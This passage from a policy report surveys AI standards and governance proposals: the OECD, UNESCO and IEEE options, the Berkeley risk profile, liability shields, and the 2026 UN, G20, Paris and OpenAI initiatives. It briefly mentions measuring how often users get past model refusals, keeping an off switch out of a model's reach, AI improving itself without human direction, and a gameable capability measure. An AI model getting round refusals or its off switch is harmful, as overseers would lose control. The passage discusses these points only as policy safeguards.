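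Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standard by why companies follow them. "Network" standards, such as Wi-Fi, benefit everyone who uses them, so they spread with little outside help. "Enforced" standards, such as those on pollution, protect other people at a company's expense. Each company would gain by ignoring them, so somebody has to check compliance and reward it or punish violations. This incentive problem gets worse the further an activity is from an ordinary sale. Cihon therefore thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort.

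The ISO 14001 standard on environmental management shows what an enforced standard can do. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications across 171 countries, although certifying one facility could cost over $100,000. Companies paid partly because a certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators. Cihon acknowledges that the standard hasn't solved the larger environmental problems. The cost would hardly deter a frontier AI developer, since some OpenAI researchers spend that much on computing in less than five days. Letting an outsider inspect unreleased research is probably the greater obstacle.

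Cihon's prediction has held up well. In 2019 the standards bodies were working mainly on market efficiency and ethics, and the leading AI laboratories were largely absent. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described standards work as focused on market efficiency and ethics. In 2026 the IEEE approved a standard on running language models efficiently, while P3395, its standard on safeguards for AI models, was still a draft.

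Cihon's paper urged leading laboratories to take part in standards work and use it to spread a culture of safety, but frontier developers have put most of their published safety commitments into their own frameworks. The most detailed shared rules are in the EU's Code of Practice, which exists because the AI Act called for it. The first AI standard to create a presumption of conformity also did so under that Act. So far, standards have served more to fill in the details of law than to replace it.

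### What the three bodies could do

#### The OECD

The OECD Council could revise the AI Principles again, but every member, including the United States, would normally have to agree. The OECD's digital policy committee already has a mandate to publish guidance on frontier models and could do so sooner. An American objection could weaken that guidance too, since OECD committees tend to work by consensus.

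Guidance could define some of the terms that developers can now interpret loosely. For example, it could treat a risk as "unreasonable" if a model's failure rate exceeds a limit the developer published before testing. It could also list changes that call for a new assessment, such as access to a new tool. National contact points could then use the guidance when handling complaints. The OECD could add matching questions to the Hiroshima questionnaire, including whether a test result has ever delayed a release.

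#### UNESCO

A binding UNESCO protocol on frontier AI would be hard to achieve. Protocols normally supplement treaties, and the Recommendation isn't one, so UNESCO would need to adopt a new convention by a two-thirds majority. The General Conference next meets in 2027. If a convention took as long as the Recommendation did, it would not be ready before 2029, by which time the United States will have left UNESCO.

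A new tool is more realistic. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment treats a frontier model as a component from another company, so UNESCO could write a version for the model's developer to complete. The developer could state which dangerous capabilities it tested for, who can copy the model's weights, and which changes would make it repeat the tests. A ministry could refuse to buy a model without a completed form. A small hospital could then read the same answers without negotiating for them.

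#### The IEEE

P3395 could require developers to measure how often users get past a model's refusals, repeat the test after specified changes, and keep the off switch where the model can't alter it. If the working group thinks the science is too unsettled for a full standard, IEEE could issue it for trial use.

### A profile for general-purpose models

A profile spells out what a general standard means for one group of users. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does this for developers of large models. The team, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, adapted two voluntary documents, NIST's AI risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894.

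Consider again the developer whose model writes malicious software in 4% of attempts. If it followed the Berkeley profile, it would:

1. set a threshold for unacceptable risk
2. list foreseeable misuse, including help with cyberattacks
3. have testers attack the model
4. use the results to decide whether to go ahead, both before release and before other major stages of development
5. report the risk to customers and the public, leaving out details that would help attackers

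This comes closer to settling whether to release the model than anything in the OECD principles. If the developer had set its limit at 1%, the result would stop the launch. But the developer chooses the limit, and could set it at 5% if it expected a bad result.

The profile is also clearer than the OECD's phrase "based on their roles" about who should act. It says a company should take on a safety task if it has substantially better information or abilities for it than others in the supply chain. The developer would then do most of the filtering of harmful requests, because it knows how the model failed.

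Barrett and colleagues have also tried the guidance on existing models and mapped it to the EU's AI Act and the commitments companies made in Seoul. The guidance is voluntary, but it shows that experts can turn general standards into specific steps without waiting for a new treaty. The OECD or the IEEE could adapt it for their own texts.

### Giving companies a reason to comply

Better wording won't help much if developers can ignore it without consequences. *Private Standards as Liability Shields* proposes that American states protect AI systems from liability if they conform to recognised, comprehensive risk-management standards. This would give developers a strong financial reason to conform, much as the data breach laws did for cybersecurity. However, a state might recognise a weak standard and take away victims' claims for very little safety in return. IEEE 2863 would be a poor choice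 because it is a recommended practice.

Hadfield and Clark would go further and create a market in regulation. Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators could write detailed technical rules and update them quickly, while elected officials kept control of the goals. For this to work, governments would have to be willing to revoke the licence of any regulator that attracted clients by being lenient.

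### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 politicians and companies put forward several new schemes, most of them voluntary.

#### The UN framework

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants the framework within a year.

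A day later, Guterres called in a Security Council speech for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only for common baselines and a framework for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not ask for a treaty on AI in general. The one-year deadline is ambitious, since UNESCO needed two years to get a general text through a body of similar size. A text that all UN members agree on within a year would probably be short and vague. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to lead the effort.

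At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, raised the more concrete idea of letting governments cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". The OECD's override clause lets AI actors decide what form the off switch takes, whereas Mottley would give one to the buyer's government. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a group of countries could put the same clause in their contracts.

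#### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
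- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the plans as a response to AI that could improve itself without human direction, a risk that neither UNESCO nor the OECD names. It is unclear from the announcement whether the Compact would bind anyone.

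The G20 is a good choice of forum because it includes both the United States and China, but getting them to agree will be harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government. The US government has recently preferred to leave more to companies. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

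#### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. "Where appropriate" gives developers as much discretion as the OECD's qualifiers do.

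President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Such a requirement would need national or EU law, but it would change the Call far more than better wording would, because a developer that refused could lose customers across a whole country.

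#### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would be a preset trigger, which the UNESCO and OECD texts lack, and it would apply to several companies at once.

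The difficulty is measuring ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that using perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer could then make its model much more capable without getting closer to the limit.

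#### Where the three bodies could fit in

Neither Guterres's list nor the British announcement gives UNESCO, the OECD or the IEEE a role, but each of the three organizations could supply something the new schemes need.

| Proposal | Main backers | Would it bind? | What the three bodies could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework | Guterres and Barbados | Not as described | UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries on readiness for AI |
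| Manchester Compact | The British government | Undecided | The G20 has already endorsed principles based on the OECD's, and the IEEE could turn British proposals into standards |
| Paris Call | France, other governments and AI companies | No, unless laws tie it to market access | The OECD could collect signatories' reports through the Hiroshima framework |
| Limits on capability | OpenAI's leaders; Anthropic has offered to collaborate | Only if developers sign an enforceable agreement or a law requires it | The IEEE's P3426 working group could develop a better measure than perplexity |

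The last of these would be the most valuable addition, because a limit means little until developers agree on how to measure it. But the P3426 group would have to switch from IQ-style tests to tests of dangerous capabilities before its authorisation expires at the end of 2027.
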